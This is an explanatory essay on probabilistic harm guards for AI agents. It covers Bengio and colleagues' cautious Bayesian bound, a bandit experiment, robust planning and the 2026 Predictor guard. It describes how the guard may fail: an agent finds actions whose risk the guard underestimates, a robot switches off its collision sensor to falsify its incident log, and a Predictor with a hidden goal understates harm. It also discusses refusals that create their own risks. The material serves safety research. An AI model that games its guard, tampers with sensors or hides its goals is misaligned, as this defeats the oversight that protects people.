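The average hides the danger because it multiplies the third theory's 0.02 by a weight of 0.08, which adds only 0.0016. At that weight, the theory would have to predict a risk of more than 9 percent per trip to push the average over the limit. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote goes well if the majority agrees with that person, but to be certain of not underestimating the risk, the committee has to use the estimate of whoever predicts the most harm.

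The average is the right probability for an agent that trusts its weights and maximises expected value, and it makes the corridor worth 10 − 4 = +6. The cautious rule is for someone who wants the risk under the true theory to be below the limit, whichever theory that is. If the next trip injures somebody, the weights become 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40, and the average rises to 0.0105. The averaging guard then closes the corridor too, but only after the injury.

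### The bound

The actual rule for keeping a theory is slightly more generous than a fixed minimum weight. The guard lists the theories from heaviest to lightest, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Let w be the weight of the true theory before any data. If α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

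P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

The theorem assumes that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that the true one is among them and has w above zero, and that the guard computes the weights exactly. It doesn't assume that conditions stay the same or that observations are independent, so it applies even when the agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

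The proof follows the weight of the true theory, W. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z a probability P\*(z), while the weighted average of all the theories gives it P̄(z). Bayes' rule multiplies W by P\*(z)/P̄(z), so it multiplies 1/W by P̄(z)/P\*(z). Since observations really occur with probabilities P\*(z), the average of that multiplier is

Σ P\*(z) × P̄(z)/P\*(z) = Σ P̄(z) ≤ 1

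So 1/W never rises on average. It can still rise by bad luck, but by Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. With k = 1/δ, the chance that W ever falls below δw is at most δ. As long as W doesn't fall that low, it is above α and the guard keeps the true theory, so the highest risk among the kept theories is at least the true risk.

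In the corridor example, w is 1/3 and α is 0.05, so δ must be above 0.15 and the guarantee is about 85 percent. If the robot's brakes are weak, the guard would drop the true theory after about 130 trips without an injury, and the chance of such a run is 7 percent. A 99 percent guarantee requires an α below 0.0033, and the guard would then open a safe corridor only after about 280 safe trips instead of 130.

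Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a source that never changes. The guard picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted risk, and after enough data that theory's predicted risk is at least the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the corridor, a hundred trips are too few. The products are 0.0006, 0.0018 and 0.0016, so the guard would pick the second theory and permit the trip.

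### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. This one had ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features set at random. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The guard started with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible hidden list.

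If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and it ended early if the guard rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with various limits on the risk per pull, and compared four guards:

| Guard | What happened |
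|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no deaths under strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Weighted average | No deaths under strict limits, frequent deaths under looser ones |
| Cautious rule | Frequent deaths with α near 1, and almost every action rejected with α near 0 |
| Largest product of weight and harm | About as restrictive as the cautious rule with a low α |

A limit of 0.1 was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because 25 pulls at that risk end in an explosion 93 percent of the time.

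The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average. At intermediate values of α, the two performed similarly, and each was sometimes better. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95 percent guarantee requires α below 0.00005. The guard was most restrictive at these low values.

A second test, also with 10,000 episodes, measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But at those values, the estimate was usually below the true risk for actions with a true risk of 0.5, so the high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions.

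### Planning for the worst case in a set

Operations researchers had worked on a related problem for decades. Their remedy for inaccurate transition estimates is the robust Markov decision process, which Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed at about the same time. It replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition functions that might be true. The planner chooses the policy whose value is highest under the worst member of the set:

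V(s) = the highest over actions a of the lowest over T in the set of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Members of the set are unweighted, so a barely plausible one counts as much as the best estimate. The set's size therefore has the same role as α.

Suppose the delivery robot's set contains every risk within ε of its estimate of 0.005. The worst risk is 0.005 + ε, which makes the corridor worth 5 − 1,000ε, and the robot takes it only when ε is below 0.005. The last two columns show what the choice costs per trip, compared with the better route, if the true risk is 0.02 or only 0.001:

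| ε | Worst-case value of the corridor | Choice | Cost if the risk is 0.02 | Cost if the risk is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | Corridor | 10 | 0 |
| 0.003 | +2 | Corridor | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −5 | Slow route | 0 | 9 |
| 0.02 | −15 | Slow route | 0 | 9 |

A small set gives no protection here, and a large one makes the robot give up a corridor that may be safe. At ε = 0.01, the set doesn't contain the true risk of 0.02, but the robot still chooses correctly because the highest risk in the set is large enough.

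Designers can let the data determine how wide a range of probabilities to guard against. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a method that builds a region containing the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, then plans for the worst case within it. After 100 safe trips, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is 0.03, so the robot keeps to the slow route. The corridor becomes worthwhile when the limit falls below 0.01, which would take 299 safe trips in total, the same number of harmless cases as for the hospital's unusual dose.

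To keep the computation manageable, planners usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for one state or action doesn't restrict the worst case for another. With this assumption, Nilim and El Ghaoui reported in their 2003 conference paper, robustness adds almost no computation. But the assumption makes planners more pessimistic when the errors are linked. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two actions, where the first leads to a good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, a planner that takes each action's worst case separately gives both a zero chance of reaching the good state. Yet choosing between them by coin toss reaches it half the time, whatever p is. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a weaker form of the assumption,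 which separates the states but can keep the actions within each state linked, so a planner can account for the benefit of the coin toss.

### When the true theory is missing

Both methods can fail if the truth is outside the set of theories. In a simple example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the guard's only theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The weights never settle. Nearly all the weight shifts repeatedly from one theory to the other, so at times the guard assigns a probability close to 1 to a false theory.

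More data can make such an error worse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II (2026)* simulates a certificate that states a minimum for the chance that every part of a system succeeds. This minimum should be correct 95 percent of the time. The model behind the certificate had the right success rate for each part and each pair of parts, but it put the chance that all of them succeed at 0.39, when the true chance was 0.33. The minimum was correct 36 percent of the time with 250 trials and only 1 percent with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number. When the model was right, the certificate worked as intended at every sample size.

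One reply is that a guard needs a theory that is pessimistic enough, even if it is not true. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration (2026)* makes this point about controllers that learn while they operate. If the corridor's real risk were 0.015, which is not on the guard's list, the weak-brakes theory would still lead the guard to forbid the trip. More data would also favour that theory, because its figure of 0.02 is the closest on the list. But if no theory includes a blocked fire exit, the guard has no pessimistic estimate of that risk.

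Another reply is to make the list enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows any causal model that someone could write in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and gives shorter ones more initial weight. Every known scientific model should then be on the list. But if the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its initial weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so α in the cautious rule of 2024 would have to be below 10⁻³⁰. The guard would then keep almost every theory that the data hadn't flatly contradicted, and some of them would predict disaster from almost any action.

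### The 2026 guard

The newer design trains a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the weighted average over theories, and doesn't use the cautious rule. The guard uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm, both if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guard withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a threshold.

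Because the measure is relative, even a small absolute increase in the probability of a rare harm can count heavily. A rise from 0.01 to 0.4 percent counts the same as a rise from 2 to 45 percent, although the second adds about 110 times as much probability.

Going back to the average brings back the corridor problem, because the guard then puts the robot's risk at 0.004 when the true risk is 0.02. The 2026 paper measures safety against the average, not the true risk, so this error wouldn't count as a failure. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be insufficient to reveal a hazard, and treat that as a separate question. They recommend wider safety margins where the network's approximation may be poor, but those margins don't correct an average that is itself too low.

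Their theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically understates harm, as if it had a hidden goal. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training target about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that can cause severe harm only if the guard makes 100 errors with each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

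That number depends entirely on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. If the guard has a blind spot about a certain kind of conversation, it could make the same mistake with every user. The paper doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and it says that C and R can't be computed directly in practice.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, plans to use the system to monitor other AI systems. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda (2026)*, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but also describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The claim about the trade-off is reasonable for hidden goals, but whoever sets a guard's threshold still has to choose between missing some harms and refusing some harmless actions.

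### Computing the weights

The bandit was small enough for exact calculation. Each further yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of theories, so 40 unknowns give about a trillion theories. The cautious rule requires the guard to find all the theories that pass the test, including unlikely ones, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to be much harder than approximating the weights.

They propose training a neural network to make the estimates quickly. In a blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates approach the exact ones as computing power grows, so the guard could improve as AI becomes more powerful. But the agent would presumably get more computing power too, and could use it to find actions whose risk the guard underestimates. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems, and the 2026 paper is theoretical and does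 not test it experimentally.

### Defining harm

A guard also needs a definition of harm. In the 2024 paper, harm is a yes-or-no event whose definition can differ between theories. If the designers' description of harm is ambiguous, the cautious rule can therefore use the most worrying plausible reading.

This helps when, for example, one theory defines harm as "someone was hurt" and another as "the incident log shows that someone was hurt". While the log is accurate, no data can distinguish the two, so their relative weights never change. A robot that switched off its own collision sensor would look harmless under the second theory. With a small enough α, the guard keeps both theories, and it can block the robot's action if the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm. The guard has to block it the first time, because a falsified log is evidence for the second theory.

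The designers still have to choose the event. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave this "very difficult normative question" open, and say that a definition able to withstand a strong optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for a guard because the Predictor is never trained to satisfy it. This argument is weaker if the guard supervises a separate agent that searches for actions the definition overlooks.

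### When refusing is dangerous

A guard that forbids an action also prevents the agent from collecting evidence that might show the action is safe. If the rival models start with equal weights, the cautious rule forbids the corridor before the first trip, so the robot never gets to test it. In the example, the evidence had to come from another robot. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This would work for a corridor that a person can steer the robot through, but it is less useful for actions that nobody has tried.

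For some policies, any guard on a language model that can produce any text must either allow some forbidden outputs or block some permitted ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard (2026)* proves that a program can avoid both mistakes only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, and some policies have no such algorithm. A guard can still block every doubtful output, but the paper points out that refusals can create risks of their own.

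The 2026 design assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and the paper says that other cases need separate analysis. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. The corridor has a 0.02 risk of injuring someone, and under one plausible theory, the delay on the slow route adds 0.03 to the patient's risk of death. With a limit of 0.01, the cautious rule rejects both routes, and the robot stops in the hallway with the blood on board. To avoid that, the designers would have to include waiting among the actions the guard evaluates and give the guard a way to choose when every option is over the limit.
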